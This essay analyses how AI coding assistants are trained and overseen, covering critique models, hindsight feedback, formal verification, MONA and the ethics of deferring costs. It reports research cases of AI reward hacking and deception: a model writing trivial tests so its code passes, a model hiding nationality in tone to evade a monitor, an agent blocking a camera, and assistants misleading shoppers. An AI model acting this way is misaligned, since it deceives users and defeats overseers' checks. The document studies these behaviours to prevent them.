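A critique model can learn to miss the flaws its raters don't know about. CriticGPT learned to leave many kinds of error out of its critiques because contractors had rarely inserted them. Contractors can insert only flaws they can think of, and they may seldom think of a script that downloads too much from someone else's server. A company could reduce this problem by having security specialists and maintainers choose some of the flaws to insert.

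The reviewer may also be the same model that wrote the code. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 248,641 pull requests written by an AI agent and reviewed by an AI tool. In 84% of them, the same product did both, though one product can run on several models.

Using the same model to write and critique code can be a serious weakness because the flaws a model leaves in its code are disproportionately ones it doesn't recognise. Suppose a program could contain 100 flaws. The model knows about 80 of them and introduces only 8 of those, through carelessness. It doesn't know about the other 20 and introduces 10 of them. If it later catches 90% of the flaws it knows about and none of the rest, it will find about 7 of the 18, or 40%. If a person had written the code and the model knew about 80% of the flaws in it, the model would find 72% of them.

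OpenAI's results are consistent with a smaller effect of this kind. Its reviewer and coding agent use the same underlying model. Authors changed their code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% of its comments on pull requests written by people. The reviewer also found fewer of the known problems in Codex's code, especially when it had little computing time. But the problems in Codex's code may have been harder to find.

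The agents tested by Sun and colleagues usually recognised the flaws in their own work when asked to look for bugs, which suggests that many of these flaws come from carelessness. A second check by the same model is therefore worthwhile. A model from another company should add more, though less than a fully independent reviewer would, because different AI reviewers tend to miss the same vulnerabilities.

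### Warnings about other people's costs

A critique can't give a developer a reason to care about costs to other people. In the earlier example of a comment that could save 120 minutes of work, suppose the developer would do only 12 of those minutes and colleagues would do the rest. The comment would then benefit the developer only if it had more than an 88% chance of being correct. A company that tuned its reviewer to show only comments developers found worthwhile would therefore remove many warnings about costs to others.

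The company can avoid relying on the developer's motives by using critiques directly in training. It could instruct a critique model to look for work passed to maintainers or traffic sent to public servers, and lower the score of any output that causes either, whatever the user thought of it. The company would then have to decide how heavily to weigh these effects, and accept that some users will like the assistant less.

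### Proofs that a computer can check

Formal verification offers more certainty than a critique. Someone states a property that a program should have, such as never reading memory outside its permitted area, and a person or an AI model writes a mathematical proof that the program has it. A separate program then checks each step of the proof. Checking a critique is easier than finding the defect oneself, and formal verification saves people much more work because they don't have to read the proof.

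Formally proving properties of software used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and, in the process, found bugs that had gone undetected for years. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) says the proofs run to a billion lines.

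The proofs are valuable against rare, severe costs because they cover every permitted input, including those an attacker would choose. Thousands of successful trials can miss a crash that only one input triggers, but a proof that the program never crashes on permitted inputs rules it out.

A proof guarantees only the property that someone stated. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 small test programs that pass data to the libraries. They show that the programs finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for inputs under 64 MB and on a mathematical model of one type of processor and the Linux operating system. Version A of the file server could satisfy all of these conditions and still give an attacker the wrong file.

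Stating a more relevant property can repeat the original mistake. Suppose a developer asks for a proof that the server returns only files whose path starts with "/safedir". The code that CriticGPT criticised might pass, and the proof would be correct, but an attacker could still read files in "/safedir-old". *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the right properties and assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells this expertise, but the folder example supports their argument.

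Some properties are also much easier to state than others. A developer can specify a limit on the memory a server uses, which would protect other programs on the same machine. There is no agreed mathematical definition of code that the next programmer can easily change, so assessing maintainability still requires judgment.

Raters may overlook a harm when they choose properties, just as they do when they judge code. But thousands of programs can use the same property, such as a correct definition of which files are inside a folder, so it is reasonable to pay a specialist to spend days on that definition. Doing so would rarely be worthwhile for a single rating.

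## Collecting feedback after the consequences are known

A specialist who defines a security property has to think of it before anything goes wrong. Raters would need less foresight if they judged an output after seeing what it led to. This is called hindsight feedback, and the consequences can be real or simulated.

### Replacing a prediction with an outcome

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. In ordinary RLHF, a rating of advice depends on the outcome the rater expects, and the advice can change that expectation. An assistant that makes people too optimistic may get better ratings even if it leads them to worse decisions.

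Let s be the facts that determine how a decision turns out, and z the user's state of mind after reading the assistant's answer. U(s, z) is the benefit the user can expect if the facts are s and they act on z. In slightly simplified notation:

Foresight value = average of U(s, z), with s drawn from b(s | z)

Hindsight value = average of U(s, z), with s drawn from P(s)

Here, b(s | z) is what the user believes about the facts after reading the answer. P(s) is the estimate from a world model, a model that predicts outcomes. The answer affects both values through z because it influences what the user does. In the foresight value, the answer also influences which facts the user expects.

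Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and a cheap one has a 20% chance of having it. Buying the cheap one is worth 1 if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't. A more expensive one certainly has 8K but is worth only 0.8 because of its price. If the assistant falsely says that the cheap one has 8K, the customer may become 95% sure of it. Based on that belief, the foresight value of the false answer is 0.95 − 0.05, or 0.90, which is higher than the 0.80 for honestly recommending the expensive television. Based on the actual 20% chance, its hindsight value is 0.20 − 0.80, or −0.60.

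The world model doesn't have to be accurate for this to work. Even if it put the chance of 8K at 60% instead of 20%, the false answer would still be worth only 0.20. Liang and colleagues keep the conversation out of the world model's prompt, so the assistant can't make the simulated outcome look better by describing the television differently. But training could still exploit a fixed error in the world model. If it wrongly simulated every television from one manufacturer as having 8K, the assistant could learn to recommend that manufacturer.

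### The shopping experiment

Liang and colleagues tested the method on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. They trained two small assistants, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, on the choices of a simulated customer played by a larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B. The customer talked to the chatbots of two competing stores, made a decision and chose the store with the better service. It made 11,000 such choices for each kind of advice. In the RLHF version, the customer chose a store straight after the conversations, while in the hindsight version (RLHS) it first learned whether its purchase met its requirement.

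The researchers also calculated the true utility of each decision. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable item scored −1. Buying a suitable item scored the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price paid.

With one training method, the RLHF version of Llama-2-7B reached a simulated satisfaction of 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, but a true utility of −0.71. The hindsight version had a lower satisfaction, 0.41, but a higher true utility, 0.18. True utility was still 0.12 when the researchers replaced the large world model with the small assistant's own model.

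Then 200 people each used one randomly assigned chatbot, based on Llama-3-8B, in one of ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the service after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the item, and the researchers used this choice to measure regret.

| | RLHF | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
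| Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The 0.05 gap in the first rating is too small to distinguish from chance, so a company that measured approval only at delivery would have had no reason to prefer the hindsight version. Yet customers of the RLHF version would have been better off, on average, buying nothing. These results are stronger evidence that people change their minds than the much smaller BITE study of everyday conversations.

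### Why code is harder than shopping

The shopping task was unusually well suited to hindsight because the researchers told participants what they needed, the purchase was imaginary, and participants learned the outcome within minutes. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture some real situations that unfold over several stages.

The chatbot also had a table of the products' features. Many of its errors were false statements that a critique model with the same table could have caught at delivery. The experiment therefore shows that feedback given in hindsight can discourage an assistant from misleading people about known facts. It does not show that a world model can predict how much work a program will need next year.

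Code is harder to handle because the assistant creates the thing whose consequences the world model has to predict, whereas it can't change a television's resolution by describing it. The world model takes the code as input, so misleading comments or a tidy layout could influence its prediction. A company could remove the comments or run the program in a simulated environment, but the assistant would still have some influence over the result.

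The simulated customer may also differ from real ones. In a separate check, about 30 people judged each of ten scenarios, and the AI preferred the same store as the majority every time. With only ten scenarios, that result is still compatible with the AI and the majority disagreeing in up to 26% of scenarios.

People who judge a choice in hindsight may also not know that there was a better alternative. In one example, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The assistant trained with hindsight feedback mentioned only a suitable $950 model, although another suitable model cost $770. The customer bought the $950 model and would have found that it met the requirement. Similarly, a developer who is satisfied with a program after a year may never learn that a much simpler one would have done the same job.

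### The case for waiting longer

Simulation avoids the wait for real consequences, but some researchers want AI companies to measure those consequences too. In the Google Research and Google DeepMind paper *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue that users' immediate preferences are a poor guide to what benefits them and society over time. They call reliance on these preferences "alignment myopia".

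The paper is concerned more with repeated use than with faults in single answers. It cites a year-long study of cancer specialists whose early productivity gains from AI came with a gradual loss of expertise. A developer who has an assistant write every database query might similarly lose the ability to check them. Each query could deserve its good rating, and even a perfect critique of it would not reveal the lost skill. The paper describes similar risks to relationships, emotional resilience and people's sense of control over their lives. It reviews other research instead of reporting an experiment, and it doesn't treat training on approval as the only cause of these risks.

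Denton and colleagues also warn that a later measure can still be the wrong one. Companies that recommend content online moved from counting clicks to estimating long-term value, but they mostly measured that value by whether people kept using the service, which addiction can also increase. Cursor has a similar problem when it tracks what happens to code after delivery. In one comparison, a newer version of its Composer agent raised the share of edits that stayed in the project by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. These results are encouraging, but developers also keep edits with flaws they haven't noticed.

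### Obstacles to real delayed ratings

Waiting for the consequences makes ratings less useful for training. Denton and colleagues point out that evidence about long-term effects usually arrives after a model has been developed and rarely influences its development. Cursor says that training on data from older versions of a model would be harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

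A theorem by Liang and colleagues shows how much a longer wait can help. Let γ be the discount factor per month, N the number of months that the rater has seen, and R the difference between the best and worst possible result in any month. Comparing two outputs on the first N months can misjudge the true difference between them by at most:

γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ)

If γ is 0.9, waiting a year reduces this limit from 9R to about 2.5R. If γ is 0.99, and later months count for nearly as much as early ones, the limit falls only from 99R to about 88R. The theorem is therefore most reassuring when later costs matter little or when R is small, but a possible break-in makes R very large.

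Attributing an outcome to one output is also difficult. Suppose that yearly maintenance on similar projects varies with a standard deviation of 100 hours, for reasons unrelated to AI, and that a better assistant saves 10 hours a year. A company would need about 1,570 projects with each assistant to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even then, it would know which assistant was better but not which of the thousands of outputs had caused the extra work.

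An assistant's mistakes can also keep the resulting losses out of the records. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026), which studies AI agents in simulated businesses, gives the example of a buyer who lets a shop's shelves run empty. Customers who leave without buying don't appear in the sales records, so demand looks lower than it is. Similarly, if a program is so awkward to change that its owner gives up on a new feature, the maintenance records will include no hours for that feature.

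Many users never report back. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that AI platforms rarely observe whether a conversation later helped with the problem that prompted it. The users who do report back may be unrepresentative. If 10% of users regret an output, but only 10% of them answer a follow-up question, compared with 30% of satisfied users, the measured regret rate will be 3.6%.

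Tracking users more closely would lessen this problem but reduce their privacy. To learn whether a login page led to a break-in, an AI company would need to keep the original conversation and connect it to the user's later code and security records. Some users would refuse, especially those with sensitive projects, and their absence would bias the data again. A short follow-up rating would be less intrusive but reveal less about the cause.

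### Which costs hindsight can reach

Hindsight is most useful for delayed costs that fall on the rater. In the example of the two file servers, suppose the developer rates them after bearing the full maintenance costs, and no break-in has happened. Version A would score 60 (100 − 40) and Version B would score 80 (90 − 10), so the developer would now choose Version B, the better one.

That choice depends entirely on maintenance. If the two versions needed the same maintenance, the 99% of developers who had no break-in would still choose Version A. A company with thousands of such servers could detect the higher rate of break-ins in its combined data, if it learned about them. But the individual comparisons used to train a reward model would include 99 choices for Version A and one for Version B, however large the loss.

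A simulation can make a rare loss visible by including an attack every time. The company must then either tell raters how likely the attack is or weight the attack by its true probability. Otherwise, raters may be too cautious, like the one who preferred Version C.

Even in hindsight, users' feedback leaves out most costs to other people, such as the traffic a script causes on someone else's server. Anderson and colleagues argue that measures of each user's satisfaction mostly miss such effects. They propose an optional mode that would measure regret and progress towards users' goals, and would also include limits on harm to other people. Some costs do come back to the user, such as when a maintainer rejects a poor pull request, but the user's disappointment doesn't reflect how much time the maintainer lost.

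Regret is also unreliable when people don't realise something went wrong, as Sharma and colleagues found with users who had acted on false beliefs. An assistant that persuaded people to be content with a bad outcome could score well even on delayed ratings.

### Why training on outcomes can backfire

Training on delayed outcomes can also teach an AI strategies that nobody understands. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, focuses on reward hacking that takes several steps, none of which is enough by itself. For example, an agent might write easy tests and then bad code that passes them. Rewarding the final result also reinforces the earlier step that made the result look good.

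Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, scores each step separately:

Ordinary reinforcement learning: reward now + expected later rewards

MONA: reward now + overseer's approval

The overseer approves a step based on an estimate of how useful it will be, without seeing what it leads to. An agent trained this way can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer expects to work. In the example, the agent gains nothing from making the tests easy, because passing them later doesn't count towards its score for writing them.

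Farquhar and colleagues tested this on the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, which wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how well they covered the problem. With ordinary training, Gemini learned to write simple tests that its programs passed, including sets in which every test had the same correct answer. Those programs did badly on separate, better tests. With MONA, Gemini scored lower during training but did better on the separate tests, although both methods used the same scores for each step.

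In a second experiment, the model summarised a loan application without stating the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers designed the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with concern. A monitor that penalised references to nationality almost never flagged the summaries. With MONA, changing the nationality didn't affect the model's decisions, and it scored about as well as possible without that information.

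In the third experiment, an agent on a simple grid pushes a box into a hole in view of a camera. If the agent blocks the camera, it can push in two boxes and collect the reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) cites published results for a neural network, which show reward hacking 91.5% of the time with ordinary training and 0% with MONA. The MONA agent did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

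All three tasks are artificial, and their designers built in an opportunity to cheat. They show that the method can work, but they don't measure how often ordinary training causes such behaviour in commercial assistants.

### What MONA gives up

An agent trained with MONA can't learn a good strategy if the overseer fails to recognise its value. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Expert players at first thought it was a mistake, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. The researchers prove that MONA finds the best strategy if the overseer has ideal foresight, which real overseers lack.

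They thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring first. They did suggest MONA for special cases in which a company can't tolerate even a few hidden failures.

MONA also does not prevent reward hacking within a single step. If an assistant writes a file server in one reply and leaves out the path check, an overseer who misses the flaw will approve the code. The overseer can also fail to account for next year's maintenance. Shorter steps may make some faults easier to see, but MONA still depends on foresight that raters often lack.

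### Hindsight or foresight

Liang and colleagues have the rater judge a simulated outcome instead of predicting one, while Farquhar and colleagues rely on the rater's foresight and keep outcomes out of the approval. Farquhar and colleagues accept that hindsight addresses a single-step problem, such as telling users what they want to hear, but think it invites multi-step reward hacking. For future systems with superhuman abilities, they consider it safer to use foresight and find other remedies for single-step problems.

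A variation of the loan experiment provides some evidence for this concern. Approval of each summary depended on the decision that a separate, unchanging model made after reading it. The model being trained learned, as before, to convey nationality through its tone, and the other model's decisions came to depend on nationality.

This is consistent with the shopping experiment. Liang and colleagues stop the assistant from influencing the simulated facts about a product, but its answer must still influence what the customer does, or the advice would be useless. In the loan experiment, the model exploited that second kind of influence. Rewarding the outcome is fairly safe when a customer buys a television that meets their needs, but less safe when an agent works on a project for days and can change the tests, records or people that determine how the outcome looks.

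A company might combine the two approaches by teaching overseers from past outcomes and still having them score new work before its consequences appear. Raters could study how last year's programs turned out, then predict how much maintenance a new one will need. Heath tried a related idea on the grid task by training a model to act as the overseer, using examples of intended and unintended behaviour. With the best version of this overseer, the agent did no reward hacking, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. That agent had about 1,500 training steps, compared with about a million in the original neural network experiment, so the low figure may reflect short training more than poor foresight.

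## When putting off a cost is the user's legitimate choice

An overseer who could predict next year's maintenance perfectly would still have to decide how much it should count against a program today. Developers often have good reasons to leave work for later. A team may throw a prototype away after one demonstration. A company with six weeks of money left may need a paying customer more than tidy code. A clumsy tax program finished before the filing deadline is more useful than an elegant one finished a week late.

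The need for the work may also be uncertain. Suppose a fix takes 10 hours now or 20 hours later, and there is only a 30% chance that anyone will need it. Waiting takes an expected 6 hours (0.3 × 20), so it saves the developer 4 hours on average. Fixing the flaw now saves time only if the chance of needing the fix is above 50%, or if the later fix would take more than about 33 hours. This calculation counts later hours the same as present ones, so a developer who waits is not being impatient.

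Work done early can also turn out to suit the wrong need. In Venners's interview *Working the Program*, the programmer Ward Cunningham said that people repeatedly design systems to make tomorrow's work easy, then find that they misunderstood that work and made it harder. If the early fix had a 50% chance of suiting the wrong need, fixing the flaw now would take an expected 13 hours, with 10 hours spent today and an average of 3 more from the 15% chance of having to do the 20-hour fix anyway.

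In three cases out of ten, the developer who waits will spend 20 hours on something that would have taken 10, and may regret it. Waiting was still the right decision given what the developer knew. A company that collected ratings in hindsight would have to average over all ten cases, because an assistant trained only on the three bad ones would learn to fix everything immediately.

### Debt taken on deliberately

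The term "technical debt" comes from a comparison that Cunningham (1992) made to describe deliberate choices of this kind. *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, his report on software for managing short-term investments, compared releasing first-version code to borrowing money. This sped up development as long as the team soon repaid the debt by rewriting the code, and the time spent on imperfect code until then was the interest. If the unfixed flaw adds half an hour of work each week, after eight weeks the interest will have used up the expected saving of 4 hours.

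Cunningham rewrote mature parts of the program many times, and compared planning everything in detail before programming to paying in full up front. The danger was leaving immature code unrewritten. Such code might work well and fully satisfy the customer, but too much of it would make the program impossible to master and could bring a whole engineering organisation to a standstill. A customer's satisfaction therefore doesn't show how much rewriting a team still has to do.

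The comparison to borrowing fits some costs much better than others. Borrowers know that they are borrowing, and their lenders have agreed to it. A developer who never noticed the six copies of the date conversion has not decided to put off fixing them. A security hole may do no harm for years and then cause a huge loss, and the customers whose records it exposes never agreed to take that risk.

### Whether later costs deserve equal weight

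Suppose the developer prefers 20 hours of work next year to 10 hours today, even though the fix is certain to be needed and their time will be just as scarce next year. This is pure time preference, which means caring less about something only because it comes later. Philosophers disagree about whether it is a mistake.

Henry Sidgwick held in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that we have reason to care less about a future experience if it is less certain, but not merely because it is later. Frank Ramsey, in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), called discounting later enjoyments ethically indefensible and blamed it on a weak imagination. He was asking how much a nation should save, so many of the people affected had no say. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), distinguished individuals from societies. He thought a person who prefers earlier benefits only because they are earlier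 is irrational, because they don't treat every moment as equally part of one life, while a society with the same preference is unjust to those who come later.

In *Time Biases* (2018), Meghan Sullivan defends temporal neutrality, the view that timing alone should not affect how much we care about something in our lives. She argues that people who favour the near future can expect their lives to go worse overall, and that when something happens is too arbitrary a difference to justify a preference. An opponent can reply that "worse overall" already assumes that every moment counts equally, so the case for neutrality depends mainly on the argument from arbitrariness.

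Derek Parfit raised two difficulties for neutrality between present and future in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). One concerns the present-aim theory, on which a person's reasons depend on what they want now. Defenders of the self-interest theory let people favour themselves over others but not the present over the future. Parfit asked why, if reasons can depend on who someone is, they can't also depend on when that person is choosing.

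The other difficulty concerns personal identity. Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological connection, such as shared memories, intentions and character, which usually weakens over the years. Someone might then reasonably care less about their distant future self than about tomorrow's. But that doesn't entitle people to treat their future selves however they like. Parfit gave the example of a boy who starts smoking although he knows it may cause him great suffering decades later. If his older self is in some ways like another person, the boy may be doing something morally wrong as well as imprudent. The argument also gives developers little reason to discount maintenance that a program will need next year, since most of them will change very little in that time.

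Other philosophers defend time preference more directly. David Hume wrote in *A Treatise of Human Nature* that preferring a lesser good to a greater one need not be contrary to reason. Lowry and Peterson argue in *Pure Time Preference* (2011) that even if timing gives no positive reason for a preference, it may still be a permissible basis for one, much as people may prefer one flavour to another.

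Impatience differs from inconsistency. A developer who always counts an hour of work a year away as half an hour today is impatient but can keep to a plan. A developer who schedules a repair for April and then postpones it when April comes is inconsistent. Sidgwick would criticise both, but someone who accepts steady impatience as a matter of taste can still object to postponing the repair.

Steady impatience can explain very little about choices over days or weeks. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) calculate in *Present Bias* that if someone cared 1% more about today than tomorrow, and discounted every later day at the same rate, a year from now would count for only 2.6% as much as today. Hardly anyone is that impatient. When a developer noticeably prefers to avoid work today rather than tomorrow, and the two days are otherwise alike, present bias is a better explanation. The philosophical dispute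 therefore matters most for costs that are years away, and the next question matters for ordinary procrastination.

### Which of two conflicting choices to respect

Economists usually judge what is good for people by what those people choose, but the developer with the April repair has chosen both to make it and to leave it. *Present Bias* acknowledges that economists don't agree on how to decide which choice should count.

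In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) respect a person's choices wherever those choices are consistent. Roughly, an option is better for someone if they never choose the alternative when both are available. If their choice depends on something like when they make it, it remains ambiguous which option is better. Some people think the earlier choice is wiser because it is made at a distance from temptation, while others think that only someone in the moment can appreciate what is at stake. Bernheim and Rangel argue that the choices alone can't settle which view is right.

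Asking people which of their choices to follow doesn't settle which is better for them either. They answer before the moment of temptation, so their answer is also a choice made in advance. On this view, the participants in Augenblick and colleagues' experiment who favoured their advance plans did not prove that those plans were better for them.

The ambiguity can be large. Suppose a developer can save one hour of work today or more time in 30 days, and gives everything after today a weight of 0.95 with no further discounting for delay. Bernheim and Rangel's result for this model implies that the later saving is unambiguously better only if it is above about 4.7 hours (1/0.95³⁰), and that today's hour is unambiguously better only if the later saving is below about 1.05 hours. Between those limits, the developer might choose either option, depending on whether they decide once or reconsider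 every day. If only single, binding decisions count, the developer's initial preference determines which option is better, and most of this ambiguity disappears.

Bernheim and Rangel set aside choices made by people who misunderstood their options. In their example, American visitors to Britain step into the road after looking only to the left, which doesn't show that they wanted to be hit by a car. Similarly, a developer who accepts the vulnerable file server without seeing its flaw has not shown a willingness to run the risk. A simple test of what the developer knew could provide evidence of such a mistake. Bernheim and Rangel leave room for paternalism mainly where most of a person's choices are unreliable, as with young children or people with dementia.

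For an assistant, this approach means explaining what the developer has missed and then accepting either decision about the April repair.

O'Donoghue and Rabin go further and usually side with the earlier plan. They favour judging a person's welfare by "long-run utility", which removes present bias but keeps any steady discounting, and they predict that economists will come to see this as the best single standard. *Optimal taxes for sin goods* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2005) applies it to potato chips. Suppose the price of a bag and its later harm to health total 10, and the buyer counts only 80% of that total when buying. A buyer who gets 9 worth of immediate pleasure will buy the bag, even though they would have decided against it a day earlier.

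Their remedies make a bad choice harder without prohibiting it. A small tax does little harm to people with good self-control, because the purchases it prevents were barely worth making, but it does more good for people who would otherwise buy too much. Another remedy is a licence, bought in advance, that exempts its holder from the tax. When people plan ahead, they consult their long-run preferences, so if they knew their future tastes exactly, a licence costing one cent would separate those who should buy chips from those who shouldn't.

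A coding assistant could apply this idea by following standards that a team set at the start of a project, and letting the team exempt specific files in advance. But asking early helps only with present bias, and a team that underestimates how long clean-ups take will be just as optimistic at the start. O'Donoghue and Rabin also warn that most people know their own interests better than a policymaker does, and that correcting one error can make another worse.

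In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object to trying to identify the preferences people would have if they reasoned perfectly. They think this approach treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and they see no evidence that such an agent exists.

"Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" gives the example of Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria according to which is displayed more prominently. It then introduces SuperReasoner, who has the same feelings as Joe but perfect information, intelligence, memory and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts may not determine how to weigh health against enjoyment. If so, he makes no error of reasoning by taking whichever is displayed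 more prominently. Joe may therefore have no hidden preference between the two.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clearly mistakes, such as a household paying more than it needs to for exactly the same electricity. Similarly, choosing the slower of two otherwise identical functions is a mistake. But a developer deciding between a free evening now and an easier month next year may be more like Joe. Infante and colleagues suggest thinking of citizens as principals and officials as their agents, since people who know that their choices depend on circumstances may still want their agents to respect those choices. An assistant that followed this advice would postpone the April repair when told to, and would not claim to be serving the developer's real self.

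Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, replies that correcting people's preferences can rest on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, and doesn't require an inner rational agent. This answers the charge of bad psychology. But the developer could make their two attitudes towards the repair fit together by giving up either one, so coherence alone doesn't show which to give up.

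### Four questions to ask about a deferred cost

These approaches all treat at least some choices made in ignorance as mistakes, so an assistant should ask whether the user knew the cost. They disagree about broken plans, but even O'Donoghue and Rabin don't object on grounds of present bias when someone makes the same choice in advance and on the day. So it is also worth asking whether the user would stand by the choice on reflection.

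These theories are also mainly about what is good for the person choosing. O'Donoghue and Rabin explicitly set aside harm to others in their analysis of taxes, and Rawls's distinction between irrationality and injustice explains why such harm needs separate treatment. A person's authority over their own future doesn't extend to other people's, so it is necessary to ask who will bear the cost.

The last consideration is whether the user can reverse the choice. Cunningham's team could undo its choice by rewriting the code, and the developer with the uncertain fix gains from waiting only because the fix will still be possible later. If a choice is easy to reverse, an assistant that wrongly defers to the user does little damage.

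The table applies the questions to three cases.

| | Prototype for one demonstration | Skipped security check on customer data | Rushed pull request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the user know the cost? | Yes, if the assistant lists its shortcuts | Often not | Perhaps not, since the maintainer's work is out of sight |
| Is the choice stable? | Usually, if the team planned to discard the code | Perhaps not, once someone explains the attack | It may change after the deadline |
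| Does the user bear the cost? | Yes | Only part of it | Mostly not |
| Can it be reversed? | Yes, by rewriting the code | The code can be fixed, but leaked data can't be recovered | The request can be closed, but the reviewing time is gone |

The prototype is an easy case. The assistant should write the quick version and list what it left out, without adding a week of engineering that nobody requested. If a developer rates the quick version highly, the rating is accurate. A company that automatically lowered such ratings to account for all later maintenance would teach its assistant to write worse prototypes. But if the demonstration goes well and the team puts real customers' data into the same program, the assistant should raise the omissions again, because the earlier approval was for a different use.

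The security check shows why an informed and stable choice is not always legitimate. Suppose the check takes an hour worth $40 and removes a 1% chance of a $5,000 loss, of which $500 would fall on the developer and the rest on customers. A developer who understands this and never wavers still saves $40 by skipping the check and takes on an expected loss of only $5. But the total expected loss is $50, so skipping the check leaves people worse off overall.

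The assistant can prepare the pull request quickly, but it should test the change, check the project's rules and tell the user what a maintainer will have to review. If the user has a deadline, they can often run the change in their own copy of the project while they wait for it to be accepted into the official version, so they benefit from the speed without burdening a volunteer.

In harder cases, the questions have to be weighed together, because one bad answer doesn't always rule out a choice. Nearly every program imposes some cost on someone else. A developer who leaves untidy code for colleagues may not have to deal with it later, but that can be acceptable if the colleagues agreed, perhaps because the team chose speed together. If a hospital's records system is down, skipping a routine check may be right even though the risk falls on patients, because the delay harms them too. Missing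 a deadline can also be irreversible, so an assistant has to weigh the harm to the user of waiting against the risk to others of rushing.

The stability of a user's preference is also easy to misjudge. Someone who changes their mind after learning about an attack was uninformed, not necessarily weak-willed. Asking a user to reflect also takes time and may annoy them, and for a ten-line script this can be more trouble than the mistake itself.

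Users often leave these matters unstated. Clients of doctors, trustees and financial advisers likewise can't specify in advance everything that should be done for them. Benthall and Shekman (2023) explain in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* that these professionals owe duties of loyalty and care, which cover what the client's instructions leave out. Courts and lawmakers turn these broad duties into specific standards, such as a rule that trustees must follow sound principles of investment. By analogy, an assistant asked for a login page could include standard protections without being told to, and leave one out only if the user understood the consequences and had the authority to accept them.

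Loyalty to the user doesn't determine what the assistant owes to anyone else, though. Benthall and Shekman advise designers to identify a system's principals, the people it serves, before assessing anyone's best interests. If the developer is the only principal, the duty doesn't cover the customers or the maintainer, and protecting them requires a separate rule.

### An optional mode for long-term well-being

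In August 2026, Anderson and colleagues argued that AI companies should offer at least one widely available, optional mode optimised for users' long-term well-being. Users would also choose the assistant's role: a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks the problem through with them, or a coach that challenges them when it matters. If the assistant disagreed, it would briefly explain why, citing evidence or the user's own goals, and the user could overrule it or change modes.

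The proposal is mainly about personal advice. For example, a person might keep asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a good answer once, but after several weeks of hearing it, the person may have put off looking honestly at the relationship. To train an assistant to notice this, a company could score single answers for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty. It could also spend more to train a model that predicts how a conversation will turn out, or to wait and compare whole conversations by how much people regretted them.

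Anderson and colleagues consider immediate preference a reasonable objective for coding. It is reasonable for a script whose user can see everything that matters about it, but much less so for the vulnerable file server. Letting users choose the assistant's role would suit programming well. A team could use a concierge for its prototype and a coach for the service that stores customers' data.

Critics could call such a mode paternalistic, because a company would be deciding what counts as living well and pressing users to accept it. Anderson and colleagues reply that users would choose the mode, see the reasons for any disagreement and be able to override it. They concede that even an optional mode can steer people through its defaults, labels and presentation, and they want these audited.

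Another reply is that an assistant trained on immediate approval also steers people. Infante and colleagues describe a version of this argument by Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein: a cafeteria has to display its food in some order, so its director might as well choose the order that is best for customers. The premise is hard to deny, but the conclusion doesn't follow if customers have no settled preference for the director to discover. The argument gives companies a good reason to disclose what each mode is optimised for, as Anderson and colleagues propose, but a weaker reason to decide what users ought to want.

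Making the mode optional weakens it in a different way. Naive developers, who are the most likely to postpone a repair every month, expect to keep to their plans and may never turn it on. Developers who do turn it on can overrule it just when they are tempted to postpone a repair. A company could offer a delay, so that switching the mode off took effect the next day. This would protect users' plans better but be a nuisance when circumstances really had changed, so users should be able to refuse the delay when they set up the mode.

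Anderson and colleagues haven't tested the mode, so nobody knows how many people would choose it or whether it would improve their lives. Its strongest defence against paternalism is the user's consent, but that consent covers only costs the user will bear. Customers and maintainers haven't chosen a mode, so they should still be protected when a developer switches from coach to concierge.
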